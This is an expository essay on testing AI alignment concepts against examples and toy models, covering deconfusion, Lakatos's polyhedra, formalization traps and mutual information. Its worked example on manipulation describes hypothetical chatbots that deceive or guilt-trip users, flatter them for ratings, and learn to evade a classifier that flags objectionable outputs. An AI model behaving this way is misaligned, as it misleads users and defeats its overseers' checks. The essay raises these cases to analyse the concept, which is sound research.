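# Testing alignment concepts against concrete examples and toy models

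## What it means to test a concept

AI alignment is the field that studies how to make artificial intelligence systems act as people intend, including systems more capable than the people who build them. Theoretical researchers in the field ask what it means for a system to have a goal, optimize something, be an agent or form an abstraction, because many arguments about dangerous and safe machines depend on these concepts. The most mathematical part of this work is agent foundations, which is the study of what agents are and how they reason, with the aim of helping alignment.

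People use ordinary words such as "goal" without trouble until someone asks whether the word applies to a particular system. Testing a concept means asking that question deliberately and early. A researcher takes the concept, or a mathematical definition of it, and tries it on specific cases, some of them invented and very small, before basing further work on it.

### Why alignment theory lacks settled concepts

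Researchers do not agree on what "AI alignment" means. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three meanings: that a system reliably does the tasks people give it, that its use does not create or worsen harmful social trends, or that it does not optimize for undesirable effects in the world. The third reflects a fear of takeover by very capable machines. These aims can conflict. Training a language model to make fewer false statements is progress for someone who wants dependable tools or less misinformation, but someone worried about takeover may object that it makes the system more competent without making its objectives safer.

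Reviews of the literature on human values in AI find similar looseness. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), an analysis of 172 papers, reports that definitions of value alignment are diverse, often shallow and sometimes missing. Most of the 94 papers that *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) covers never define values and use preferences as a stand-in. Dovetail, a research group in the neighbouring field of agent foundations, describes its own field in much the same way on its wiki page *Pre-paradigmatic*. The term "pre-paradigmatic" comes from the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn and means that researchers have no agreed set of concepts, theories and methods. According to Dovetail, researchers in agent foundations do roughly agree on which phenomena and problems a future theory should deal with.

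Alignment concepts are hard to test partly because some of the systems they must cover have not been built. A chemist who is unsure what should count as an acid can examine a sample, but alignment researchers have no samples of future systems. Experiments on present systems help, but somebody still has to argue that the property they measure is the one that will matter later, and that argument already requires the concept.

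Nate Soares (2018) gives an example of a plausible phrase that is hard to define in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that worked on agent foundations. Soares suggested that some alignment difficulties arise only once a system is "reasoning about the real world", which the chess program Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo were not doing. The phrase cannot require that the true universe be among the possibilities the system considers, because ancient humans reasoned perfectly well without knowing that physical equations describe the world. It might instead require the system to contain a small representation of the whole of reality, but then someone has to explain why a hunter-gatherer's confused picture of a forest full of spirits counts as one and a chessboard does not. Soares had no answer, and suspected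 that the questions were themselves confused.

### Deconfusion, concepts and formalizations

Soares calls the remedy deconfusion, which means reaching the point where one can "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He gives the example of infinity. At ten he wondered how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if one subtracted infinity from both sides. He says the best mathematicians of 1700 were no better off. At twenty he was no longer confused, because he had learned the concepts that later mathematicians developed, though he was no match for Georg Cantor, who worked out the modern theory of infinite sets. For Soares, much of the value of deconfusion is that it can be passed on to others in this way. He counted "optimization" among the terms he still had to explain carefully to avoid talking nonsense.

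Concepts, formalizations, and toy models are easy to confuse. A concept is the informal notion a researcher wants to understand. A formalization is a mathematical definition meant to make that notion precise. A toy model is a system kept small and simple so that someone can fully work out the consequences of a definition.

The standard example of a successful formalization is the Turing machine, from the theory of computation. Early in the twentieth century, mathematicians shared the concept of an "effective method", roughly a procedure that a person could carry out step by step with no ingenuity. The Turing machine, an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on a tape by fixed rules, formalized that concept. In a published conversation with Elizabeth, Alex Altair said he expects agent foundations to mature in the same way, when someone publishes a framework that other researchers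 recognize as right. He also said that the field does not yet reduce anyone's confusion.

Recognition of this kind cannot prove that a definition matches an informal idea, because a proof starts from definitions and the idea has none. A formula may be consistent and elegant but still describe the wrong thing. Researchers can instead collect evidence from cases, and there are three main ways to do so.

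### Three tests

The simplest way to test a concept is to sort known cases with its definition and compare the result with what everyone already believes. Suppose someone defines a fish as an animal that lives in water and has scales. A sea snake is then a false positive, because the definition wrongly includes it. A catfish, which has no scales, is a false negative, because the definition wrongly excludes it. It is worth looking for both errors, since fixing the first means adding a condition and fixing the second means removing one. Sorting works only where people already agree about the cases, and in alignment theory they often agree about a few clear ones and argue about the rest.

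Another test is to compute what the definition implies in a toy model. For example, one could measure how different two coins are by subtracting their chances of landing heads. By this measure, a coin with a 50% chance and one with a 51% chance are exactly as different as a coin that never lands heads and one that does so 1% of the time. Yet telling the first two apart takes roughly ten thousand tosses, while a single head rules out the coin that never lands heads. If "different" was supposed to mean "easy to tell apart", subtraction is the wrong formalization. The model is small enough to work out without an experiment, so faulty measurement can't explain the result.

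The remaining test applies once a definition is used in theorems. A researcher looks for a counterexample, a case that meets every condition of a theorem but violates its conclusion. Finding one proves that something is wrong, but it does not show whether the fault lies in the definition, an unstated assumption or the proof, and people can disagree for a long time about what to do next. Mathematics has a well-documented case of such a disagreement.

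### Lakatos and the polyhedra

In *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, the philosopher of mathematics Imre Lakatos (1963) retold the history of a formula about polyhedra as a dialogue between a teacher and pupils who argue with each other, with the real history in the footnotes. Polyhedra are solids with flat faces, such as cubes and pyramids. A cube has 8 vertices, or corners (V), 12 edges (E) and 6 faces (F), so V − E + F = 2. In 1750 Leonhard Euler noticed that V − E + F is also 2 for other polyhedra, and conjectured that it is 2 for all of them.

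The teacher offers a proof that goes back to Augustin-Louis Cauchy in 1811. If the polyhedron is hollow and made of thin rubber, we can cut out one face and stretch the rest flat on a blackboard. Because one face is gone, the flat network must now give V − E + F = 1. We then draw diagonals until every region is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total doesn't change. Next, we take the triangles away one by one. Each step removes either one edge and one face, or two edges, one vertex and one face, so the total again stays the same. The last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, as required.

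A pupil objects that taking a triangle from the middle of the network removes only a face. The step is therefore false as stated, though the formula still holds for the cube. Lakatos calls this a local counterexample because it refutes a step of the argument. Several global counterexamples follow, which refute the conclusion.

| Solid | V | E | F | V − E + F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
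| Cube with a cubic hollow inside it | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 |
| Square picture frame, mitred corners | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 |
| Small cube standing on the top face of a larger one | 16 | 24 | 11 | 3 |

Simon Lhuilier, who published the hollow cube example in 1812–13, got the idea from a collection of minerals in which some crystals enclosed others. The picture frame is also a counterexample to the first step of Cauchy's proof. Its surface cannot be laid flat after one face is removed, because the frame inflates into a ring, not a ball.

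What should a mathematician do about the frame? Three replies run through the dialogue, and all three turn up again in alignment theory.

One response to a counterexample is to **reject the case**, which Lakatos calls monster-barring. In *Proofs and Refutations*, the pupil Delta insists that the hollow cube is two polyhedra, one inside the other, and that the picture frame is not a polyhedron. Delta redefines "polyhedron" to exclude each new counterexample. Another pupil, Alpha, sarcastically suggests defining a polyhedron as anything for which V − E + F = 2, which would leave nothing to investigate. Alpha's objection is fair, but in the final part of the book a pupil points out that nobody in Euler's day had meant to include picture frames, so the critics had stretched the word. Rejecting a case can therefore be right, but it needs a reason other than the wish to save the formula.

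**Narrowing the definition** means accepting the case as genuine and adding a condition so that the definition or theorem no longer covers it. A crude version lists the known exceptions, saying that the formula holds for polyhedra without cavities, without tunnels, and so on. The teacher replies that nobody can know when such a list is complete. He instead finds the step of the proof that failed and makes it the condition. The formula then holds for "simple" polyhedra, those that can be stretched flat once a face is removed. This repair also fails. A small cube standing on a larger one is simple in this sense but gives 3, because the exposed part of the larger cube's top is a ring, and one diagonal drawn across a ring does not cut it in two. So the teacher adds that every face must split in two when cut along a diagonal. *A Formal Approach to Lakatosian Heuristics* (2012) treats the list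 of exceptions and the condition drawn from the proof as separate strategies. The second is better, since only it explains why the excluded case fails, but both keep the old concept and claim less about it.

By the end of the dialogue, the pupils have replaced the concept of a crystal-like solid with one about surfaces and how they stretch. They have noticed that Cauchy's proof never used flat faces or straight edges. It works just as well on a globe with a political map drawn on it, provided no country or sea is ring-shaped, though nobody before Cauchy would have called a globe a polyhedron. *An Examination of Counterexamples in Proofs and Refutations* (Bağçe and Başkent, 2009) gives the modern formula as V − E + F = 2 − 2g, where g, the genus, is the number of holes through the solid. A cube has g = 0, so V − E + F = 2. A frame has g = 1, so V − E + F = 0. The frame was a counterexample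 to the old theorem but is an instance of this more general one.

The frame also shows how a test that a definition seems to pass can mislead. If the diagonal lines at the mitred corners are left out, the front and the back are each a single ring-shaped face, and the count becomes 16 − 24 + 10 = 2. This matches Euler's formula, as Bağçe and Başkent note, but only because the effects of the hole and the ring-shaped faces cancel. Someone who tried the formula only on that version would have counted the frame as support for it.

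### Four tools, explained with a coin

Most formalizations that alignment theorists propose use a small set of mathematical ideas. Four of these recur, and the example of a coin is enough to explain them.

A **utility function** is a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. The sizes of the numbers matter as well as their order. Suppose someone gives heads a utility of 10, tails 0 and a cancelled toss 4. The expected utility of tossing a fair coin, which is the average utility weighted by probability, is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so they would rather toss than cancel. If the cancelled toss had a utility of 6 instead, they would rather cancel, even though the order of the three outcomes is the same. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, doesn't change any choices.

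A **policy** is a rule that specifies what a system does in each situation, or the probability that it takes each action. For example, a machine that inspects a coin after the toss could have the policy of leaving heads alone and turning tails over, which makes the coin end on heads every time. A less reliable policy leaves heads alone but turns tails over with probability 0.8, so a fair coin ends on heads with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9.

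**Entropy** measures how uncertain an outcome is, in bits. An outcome with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so an outcome with probability 1/2 has 1 bit of surprise and one with probability 1/4 has 2. Entropy is the average surprise, H = Σ p log₂(1/p), summed over all outcomes. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a two-headed coin has 0. The coin that the unreliable machine leaves, which has a 0.9 probability of heads, has an entropy of about 0.47 bits. A coin with a 0.9 probability of tails has the same entropy, because entropy depends on how spread out the probabilities are, not on which outcome is more likely.

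**Kullback–Leibler divergence** measures how far one probability distribution P is from another, Q. It is D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x)), the average number of bits of evidence per observation in favour of P over Q when P is true. The divergence from the machine's coin to a fair coin is about 0.53 bits, and from the fair coin to the machine's it is about 0.74. Because the order matters, divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense, but it does fix the fault in the subtraction rule. The divergence of the 51% coin from the 50% coin is only about 0.0003 bits per toss, while that of the 1% coin from the coin that never lands heads is infinite, since a single head rules out the second coin.

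## What experienced researchers advise

Several researchers warn against using measures such as entropy or divergence too soon, which is tempting for anyone who has just learned to compute them. Adam Shimi (2021) gives the fullest warning in *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion*. He thinks that writing equations from the start is often a trap. Shimi came to alignment from theoretical computer science, where a proof settles whether a solution works. In deconfusion, he found that an argument could seem tight one week and fail the next, when a colleague questioned the meaning of a word. Starting with equations seemed the obvious way to prevent this.

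### The trap of the early formula

Shimi calls the trap obsessive formalization. A researcher who is tired of vague discussion writes down an ad hoc definition, a formula with some sensible properties but no argument for choosing it over its rivals, and starts proving things about it. The proofs may be correct, but the researcher is now studying the formula instead of the concept, and is so relieved to be doing mathematics again that they easily forget to check whether the two match.

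Shimi had made this mistake himself with goal-directedness, which roughly means behaving as if pursuing a goal. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, pointed it out, and their discussion led Wentworth to write a general argument against ad hoc definitions. Shimi had also published a post arguing that he could clarify goal-directedness without looking at what people needed the concept for. He later decided this was wrong too.

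Shimi also warns against judging a definition by the standards of pure mathematics. Most of the successes he lists needed only simple tools. Alex Turner, for example, used elementary arguments about symmetry to clarify what it means for a system to seek power. A possible exception is infra-Bayesianism, Vanessa Kosoy's theory of reasoning under uncertainty, which uses measure theory and functional analysis, though Shimi isn't sure it needed them. Advanced mathematics may still help later, in studying the consequences of a simple definition. Elegance is welcome, but an elegant definition that loses a crucial detail of the concept is at best a simplified version of it.

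Arranged in the order in which someone might use them, Shimi's remedies make a procedure:

1. Stay informal for a while. Explain the concept without mathematics, and list things it should cover and things it should not. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who worked with MIRI, told Shimi that he keeps his own ideas vague until they settle into a final formal shape.
2. Pick one application and work out what it requires of the concept. Shimi took this step from Wentworth.
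3. Build several toy models, if possible ones that contradict each other. It is then obvious that you can't just adopt one of them, and the contradiction shows where two intuitions disagree.
4. If you feel certain about a formula, be suspicious. A clean formula inspires more confidence than it has earned.
5. Imagine that the definition has failed, and look for where. This works better if you can pretend to believe it.

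For the last step, Shimi looked for cases where his formalization of goal-directedness barely distinguished a goal from its opposite. The coin-turning machine shows why these cases are worth checking. If we measured how strongly a machine pursues heads by the entropy of the coin it leaves, a machine that pursues tails just as strongly would get the same score, because entropy doesn't depend on which side is favoured.

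Wentworth added a correction in the comments that one application is only a start, and that he generally doesn't expect a good deconfusion from fewer than three. He compares the process to triangulating a point on a map. He takes the applications one at a time at first because each makes some constraint easy to notice. The researcher then looks at what that constraint looks like in the other applications.

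When a reader asked how to choose the applications, Wentworth answered that he looks for ones that feel as different as possible while still seeming to involve the same phenomenon. The reason follows from his map comparison, since sighting a church tower from two neighbouring windows gives only a poor estimate of its distance. Using three applications is a rule of thumb from his own practice, and he gives no further argument for that number.

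Shimi thinks his advice would do most harm to people trained in philosophy or in social sciences other than economics, who already distrust formulas and should build more mathematical models. John Wentworth (2022), in *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects*, describes the same two types of people. Some stay abstract and never operationalize an idea, meaning they never make it precise enough to measure or prove things about. Others settle too early on an ad hoc version. Researchers can get a fair idea of which mistake they tend to make from their own notes. If the notes contain pages of formulas without a single example, it is probably time to list some, and if they contain pages of discussion that no example could refute, it is probably time to write a formula.

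Shimi and Wentworth disagree about whether every concept has a correct precise version. Commenting on Wentworth's principles, Shimi said that sometimes there is none, and that people who become attached to a neat version stop seeing what it leaves out. Wentworth replied that when there is none, the concepts were usually already confused. Another commenter objected that this assumes everything important has a description short enough for a person to write down. Wentworth's reply is also hard to refute, because whenever nobody finds a good precise version, he can call the concept confused.

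### Examples in place of definitions

Wentworth goes further than Shimi on non-mathematical writing. In *When Are Circular Definitions A Problem?* (2024), he writes that anyone who uses a definition in such writing is probably making a mistake and should give a few examples instead. He says this applies especially to people who think defining their terms makes them rigorous when they are not doing any mathematics. He considers definitions necessary once someone is ready to do mathematics, and he offers a way to check them.

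Suppose a landlord defines a big dog as one that isn't small and a small dog as one that isn't big. These definitions are redundant, so they don't determine whether any dog is big or small. Giving a Great Dane as an example of a big dog and a terrier as an example of a small one would settle those two cases. Circular definitions can work if they aren't redundant. The equations x = y − 1 and y = x/2 define each number in terms of the other, yet their only solution is x = −2 and y = −1. But x = y − 1 and y = x + 1 are equivalent, so x could be any number. Researchers can therefore test a set of definitions by checking which cases it settles.

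Producing good examples is harder than it sounds. In *SotW: Be Specific*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky (2012) borrows an illustration from the linguist S. I. Hayakawa. Someone asked what "red" means could say that it is a colour, and then that a colour is a quality things have, but each answer is broader and less informative than the last. They could instead tell the listener to look at the traffic light when cars stop at a junction, or at the trucks in a fire station. Yudkowsky watched the founders of a dating company give investors an overly abstract answer when asked what their software did. They said it provided better connections for people, a description that also fits Facebook and once fit the telegraph.

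Yudkowsky guesses that an example needs enough detail for listeners to check the disputed claim themselves. He compares two ways of showing that 7 times any positive whole number below 5 is less than 50. One can derive it from general rules, or write out 7, 14, 21 and 28 and look. One founder kept telling investors that his product beat a rival's and that he had paying customers. The investors wanted an example they could inspect, and he eventually gave them one. His customers could choose to track only visitors who had spent more than $200, which the rival's product reportedly didn't allow.

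In a passage that Yudkowsky quotes, the physicist Richard Feynman describes using the same technique on mathematics. While mathematicians listed the conditions of a theorem, Feynman imagined an object that met them, such as a ball that changed colour and grew hair as conditions were added. When they stated the theorem, he checked whether it was true of his ball. He was looking for a counterexample, but he built his example before he heard the conclusion, so he couldn't choose one that suited it.

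Simon Skade, an alignment researcher who has tried to model his own thinking, works out what each abstract goal or hypothesis means for a particular example. "I want to see why some thoughts arise" could mean spotting a strategy he often uses, or explaining why the thought of a longer hike led to the thought of missing a phone call that evening. If he can't produce an example, he concludes that he is still confused. He also recommends studying narrow cases, such as the exact chain of thoughts used on one combinatorics problem, before guessing at the general strategies a mind uses.

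None of these authors offers much evidence that the advice can be taught in writing. Yudkowsky reports that at workshops on reasoning skills, an exercise in which people named examples of a category did not seem to work. Participants instead picked up the skill from instructors who kept asking them to be more specific and were specific themselves.

Researchers can also use examples to test an idea in ways other than sorting. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vet Abstractions*, suggests looking for patterns in a set of examples and asking which abstraction fits them. If an abstraction should treat two situations alike, one can check that it does. If two abstractions cover the same case, one can apply both and see whether the conclusions agree. Hanson's main criticism of discussions of AI risk is that people accept new abstractions without testing them in these ways. He thinks they trust these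 ideas too much because they are proud of being able to reason with ideas that others can't follow.

### Names that promise too much

Researchers can fail to test a definition because its name already sounds right. In the 1970s the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that AI researchers would call the main loop of a program "understand", which assumed what they needed to show. He suggested calling it G0034 instead and seeing whether they could still convince anyone that G0034 implements some part of understanding.

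Alex Turner makes the same complaint about alignment research and machine learning today. One of his examples is "reward". In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error, the reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to adjust the system, but the word suggests something the system wants. A trained system might come to want high reward, but that claim needs its own evidence, and the name makes it seem true by definition. Turner has similar doubts about "agent", "utility", "optimization pressure" and "power-seeking". He accepts that some of these terms are useful for communication, but recommends replacing them at least in private thought, even with something as clumsy as "artifact equilibrated under policy update operations" for "optimal".

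A researcher can quickly test an argument with McDermott's trick, which is to replace the key word with a meaningless label, keep only the properties in the word's definition, and see which steps still follow.

Turner also finds it odd that people say they worry about "goal-directed optimizers", don't know exactly what those are, and so plan to work on deconfusion. His criticism is fair if the worry rests on the phrase alone, but people can have good reason to fear something they cannot define. They feared contagion long before anyone knew about germs, because they could point to households where one person after another fell ill.

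### How concrete, and how soon

In 2022, researchers argued about whether a problem can be worth working on when nobody can give an example of it. They were commenting on a post by Soares, *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*. Soares reviewed a series of research plans and judged that most avoid what he calls the sharp left turn, a point at which a system's abilities start to extend far beyond its training while its alignment does not.

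Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, replied that this was too vague to guide research. He recommends working on the hardest difficulties that researchers can state concretely, and he builds his own method on stories of how a particular design would fail. He wanted Soares to describe what a system might be computing when it takes the turn, so that researchers could check whether a given plan would work in that case.

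Wentworth objected that Christiano was assuming away the hard part, which is often finding a faithful concrete version of a problem. He argued that concentrating on one failure of one strategy produces a version that is too narrow and may not matter for other strategies. He preferred to look at similar failures across many strategies and find a formulation that unifies them. He also thought it a mistake to ignore evidence that nobody can yet formalize, and compared this to refusing to believe that an updated vaccine works until a large trial is over.

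Christiano answered that a difficulty can be concrete without being formalized, as long as one can discuss examples of it, say where it would show up in a plan, and change one's mind if it doesn't. He was happy to generalize from many failures, which his group does every day, but he complained that nobody had derived the sharp left turn that way, since existing plans fail for simpler reasons first. Wentworth called this a good reply and said he basically accepted it.

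Elsewhere in the thread, though, Wentworth said his approach uses strictly more evidence than Christiano's. One commenter worried that a researcher who followed Wentworth could spend unlimited time formalizing a part of the problem that doesn't exist. Wentworth thought this unlikely, because attempts to formalize a pattern that isn't there should fail. Shimi's account of obsessive formalization gives some reason to doubt this, since a researcher can formalize the wrong thing without noticing.

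Christiano and Soares disagree less than their tone suggests, since both want to generalize from several examples. They differ over how much weight an intuition deserves before there are examples to support it. Christiano's demand for examples seems reasonable for deciding what to work on, because an example gives others something to check. It is weaker as a test of whether a danger is real. The systems Soares fears don't exist yet, so we would expect to have no actual cases whether or not he is right, and invented cases are limited by their inventors' imagination.

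Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who has worked on alignment theory for about a decade, combines the two habits in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*. He tells newcomers to break five proposals, then invent one or two of their own and break those too, and to do five or ten times as much of this as they otherwise would. They should start with complete proposals, because if they examine only one component, they might miss that the difficulty has moved to another. After each failure they should generalize boldly, for example to "no proposal can work unless it does X", and then attack the generalization. He acknowledges that he gives no evidence or justification for this advice. But generalizing from each failure addresses Wentworth's worry about narrowness, and it produces a claim definite enough for Christiano to refute.

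### A worked example: manipulation

In his 2022 post, Soares mentions a concept that needs this treatment. A truthful AI would have to translate its own concepts into human ones, and someone would have to decide which translations count as manipulative. So take the claim "this system is manipulating its user", and begin with an auditor who reviews a company's chatbots and must decide which to withdraw. Four definitions seem worth trying:

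- **Influence:** the system's output changes what the user does.
- **Falsehood:** the output contains a false statement.
- **False belief:** the output gives the user a false belief.
- **Objection:** the system picks the output for its effect on the user, and the user would object on learning how it does so.

The table applies them to five cases about which most people would agree. An asterisk marks a wrong verdict.

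| Clear case | Manipulation? | Influence | Falsehood | False belief | Objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A booking bot says two rooms are left when there are forty, and the user books | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A loan bot quotes the true rate for the first month, having predicted that the user will assume it lasts, and the user signs | Yes | Yes | No* | Yes | Yes |
| A companion app asks "Leaving already?" at each attempt to log off, so that the user feels guilty and stays | Yes | Yes | No* | No* | Yes |
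| A navigation program correctly reports a closed bridge, and the driver turns round | No | Yes* | No | No | No |
| A weather program with a broken sensor reports that it is dry, and the user gets wet | No | Yes* | Yes* | Yes* | No |

Three of the four definitions fail. The influence definition gives two false positives, because all useful information changes what people do. The falsehood definition misses the loan bot and the companion app, and wrongly includes an honest malfunction. The false-belief definition classifies the loan bot correctly but misses guilt, which can work without deceiving anyone. The objection definition classifies all five cases correctly, and it needs both of its conditions, because the first excludes the broken sensor and the second excludes the closed bridge.

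Five doubtful cases put more strain on it:

1. A program shows a smoker frightening pictures of diseased lungs, at the smoker's own request.
2. A food-ordering app lists salads first, because people tend to choose what they see first.
3. A chatbot praises everything a user writes, because people gave praise high ratings during its training.
4. A recommender built to maximize viewing time shows a viewer angrier and angrier videos, and the viewer's politics harden.
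5. An advanced system explains a plan to its operators in a simplified way, because they lack the concepts for the full version, and they approve it.

The smoker has no objection, so the first case is not manipulation. For the salads, Hanson's suggestion helps. If the app listed crisps first instead, the mechanism would be the same but more users would object, so whether the definition counts it as manipulation depends on what people think of salad. Someone who thinks manipulation depends only on the method will reject the definition here, while someone who thinks it depends on the user's wishes will keep it.

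The phrase "picks the output for its effect" is vague when applied to the chatbot and the recommender. The recommender may only calculate which video will keep the viewer watching longest, without representing politics at all. The chatbot might not predict the user's reaction, since its training favoured praise. The auditor has to say whether the system itself must predict the effect, or whether it is enough that training favoured outputs with that effect. The second reading covers both systems, but it covers the recommender only for its effect on viewing time, not on politics.

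A toy model finds another ambiguity. Suppose 30% of a shop's second-hand phones are sound. A customer gains 1 by buying a sound phone, loses 1 by buying a faulty one, and buys whenever the chance of a sound one is at least 50%. An honest machine recommends only the sound phones, so it sells 30% of them and customers gain 0.3 on average. A second machine recommends every sound phone and three in seven of the faulty ones. It therefore recommends 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6 of the phones, and half of those are sound. Customers who know exactly how it works will still buy, so it sells twice as many phones, but their average gain falls to 0. (The numbers come from a courtroom example by the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow.)

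Whether these customers object depends on what "object" means. They would prefer the honest machine, but knowing how the second one works doesn't change what they buy. So the second machine manipulates them if "object" means "would prefer a different machine", but not if it means "would decide differently". A machine that flatters customers into buying phones they still think are probably faulty manipulates them in either sense, since learning the reason for the flattery might well stop the sale.

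The next step is to imagine that the definition has failed. For example, a system might first persuade its users that there is nothing wrong with being steered. They would then object to nothing, so the system would count as non-manipulative under the definition even though it had manipulated them thoroughly. The auditor could instead ask whether users would have objected before they first used the system. But this test could wrongly flag a language program if a shy pupil would have objected to its methods beforehand but was later won over by legitimate means.

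Wentworth's rule requires at least two more applications. An engineer who wants to train a chatbot not to manipulate people can't interview every user, and would have to use another program to predict their objections. The chatbot might then learn to avoid whatever that program flags while still doing things users would object to. The fifth doubtful case is a third application. The definition gives no answer there because it depends on what the operators would say if they learned how the system picked its explanation, and they lack the concepts to learn that.

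## Measuring information: correlation and its replacement

Wentworth built his argument against ad hoc definitions around a more familiar concept than goal-directedness, the amount of information that one variable carries about another. A noisy thermometer, for example, carries some information about the temperature of an engine. Wentworth (2021), in *What's So Bad About Ad-Hoc Mathematical Definitions?*, tells an invented story in which the statistician Karl Pearson proposes to measure this with the square of his correlation coefficient:

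ρ(X, Y) = (E[XY] − E[X] E[Y]) / (σ_X σ_Y)

Here E is the average and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely a variable spreads. The squared coefficient lies between 0 and 1 and has several sensible properties. It is 0 if neither variable carries any information about the other, and if it is 1, each variable determines the other exactly. It is also symmetric, so X carries as much information about Y as Y does about X, and it is easy to calculate.

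Engineers at Bell Telephone then have to build secure communications for the military. They make sure the data an enemy can see has zero correlation with the secret message. A few years later, a colonel tells them that the enemy has been reading the messages.

For example, let the visible signal X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the secret be Y = X², where 1 means "attack" and 0 means "wait". The average of X is 0, and so is the average of XY, because XY = X³, which equals X for these three values. The correlation is therefore 0, yet the enemy can learn the secret by squaring the signal. Correlation detects straight-line relationships, but here Y falls as X goes from −1 to 0, then rises by the same amount as X goes from 0 to 1.

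Pearson's sensible properties didn't rule this out. They guarantee that no information means zero correlation, but the engineers needed zero correlation to mean no information. The engineers could patch the design by requiring that the signal's square, its sine and so on also be uncorrelated with the secret, but this repair has the same weakness as the lists of exceptions in Lakatos.

### What singles out mutual information

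In the story, Claude Shannon of Bell Labs has a better measure. The mutual information of X and Y is the average number of bits a sender saves when communicating X if the receiver already knows Y:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

H(X) is the entropy of X, and H(X|Y), the conditional entropy, is the average entropy of X that remains once Y is known. In the small case, a sender needs 1.585 bits on average to communicate X. If the receiver already knows Y, the sender needs no bits when Y is 0 and one bit, for the sign, when Y is 1, which happens two times in three. The average falls to 0.667 bits, a reduction of 0.918. In the other direction, communicating Y takes 0.918 bits on average if the receiver knows nothing and 0 if the receiver knows X, so the reduction is again 0.918.

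Mutual information is also the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the variables' actual joint probabilities from those they would have if they were independent. It is therefore zero only when the variables are independent, which is the converse the engineers needed.

Wentworth argues that the important difference is how many formulas each argument allows. Many formulas have Pearson's properties. For example, one could replace X and Y with eˣ and eʸ before calculating the squared correlation, and the result would still be 0 when there is no information and 1 only when each variable determines the other. In the small case this formula gives about 0.07 instead of 0, and Pearson's properties give no reason to prefer either number. Shannon's argument about message length, with a couple of approximations, leads to only one formula.

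Wentworth borrows an analogy from Shimi, in which intuitive arguments are like equations and a definition is like their solution. Suppose people believe that information has certain properties, and that a message is safe if the enemy has no information about it. If many formulas have those properties, there is little reason to expect any one of them to keep messages safe, since the intuition about safety may be true only of a different one. If only one formula has them, either it keeps messages safe or some intuition was wrong. A formula picked from many is a proxy, which may work well until someone has a reason to find the cases where it fails, as the enemy did. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to become unreliable once people optimize for it.

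A reader asked whether it was arbitrary to assume that only one measure can be right. Wentworth replied that the arguments don't have to pick out a single formula, but the set of formulas they pick out has to match the intuition. For example, the equation x² + y² + z² = 1 is enough to describe a sphere. If the intuitive concept was a circle, the equation isn't enough, and choosing one circle on the sphere would be ad hoc.

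Some definitions look ad hoc only because nobody has mentioned the argument for them. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is the right measure of spread for predicting sums, though another reader complained that it is no better motivated than the average distance. When many independent copies of a variable are added up, the spread of the total depends on the variance of each copy. Two variables with the same average distance from the mean can have totals that spread differently.

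*An axiomatic characterization of mutual information* (Fullwood, 2021) proves that mutual information is the only function, up to a constant factor, that satisfies six axioms. One is that a variable that never changes shares no information with anything, and another is symmetry. Conditional entropy satisfies the other five axioms, even though it measures the uncertainty that remains rather than the information gained. The uniqueness result therefore depends on symmetry, which is the first axiom to fail when observers have limited computing power.

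### Ad hoc is not the same as unrigorous

A commenter described early calculus as ad hoc because Newton and Leibniz used infinitesimals, nonzero quantities smaller than any ordinary positive number, without a rigorous foundation. Mathematicians later replaced them with limits, and Abraham Robinson didn't make infinitesimals rigorous until the 1960s. Wentworth disagreed. He considered a definition ad hoc if intuitive arguments don't justify its particular form, whether or not anyone can prove theorems with it. He thought infinitesimals were, at least at first, less ad hoc than limits, because they matched people's idea of what calculus was about.

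Squared correlation has the opposite fault. It has an exact definition and plenty of theorems, and none of them would have helped the engineers.

### A link that nobody can use

Mutual information fails on a different case, which another commenter proposed. Someone picks a random 256-bit number X, publishes the cryptographic hashes hash(X) and hash(X + 1), and deletes X. If the hash function never gives two inputs the same output, the first hash determines X, which determines the second hash, so the two share 256 bits of mutual information. But as far as anyone knows, the only practical way to recover an unpredictable input from its hash is to guess. An observer would have to search through about 10⁷⁷ numbers to use the link, which no real computer could do, so in practice the two hashes might as well be unrelated.

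The same problem affects the secret messages. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* that intercepted coded messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because unlimited computation would reveal the plans. Shannon proved that a cipher can achieve zero mutual information only with a random key at least as long as the message. Requiring zero would be safe, but it would rule out almost every cipher now in use.

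One reply was that mutual information has a well-defined practical meaning, because it gives the capacity of a noisy channel, the highest rate at which people can send messages through it reliably. A line that flips one bit in ten can carry at most 0.53 bits of message per bit sent. The first commenter answered that a channel that hashes its input has perfect mutual information but is fairly useless for sending messages. That goes a little too far, since the two parties could agree to use only a million inputs, and the receiver could hash them all in advance and look up each output. This would carry about 20 bits per use, far short of 256. The defender also conceded that capacity describes what is possible over unlimited uses of a channel and reveals little about a single use. Mutual information is the right measure for the problem Shannon solved, but what an observer can learn is usually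 a different problem.

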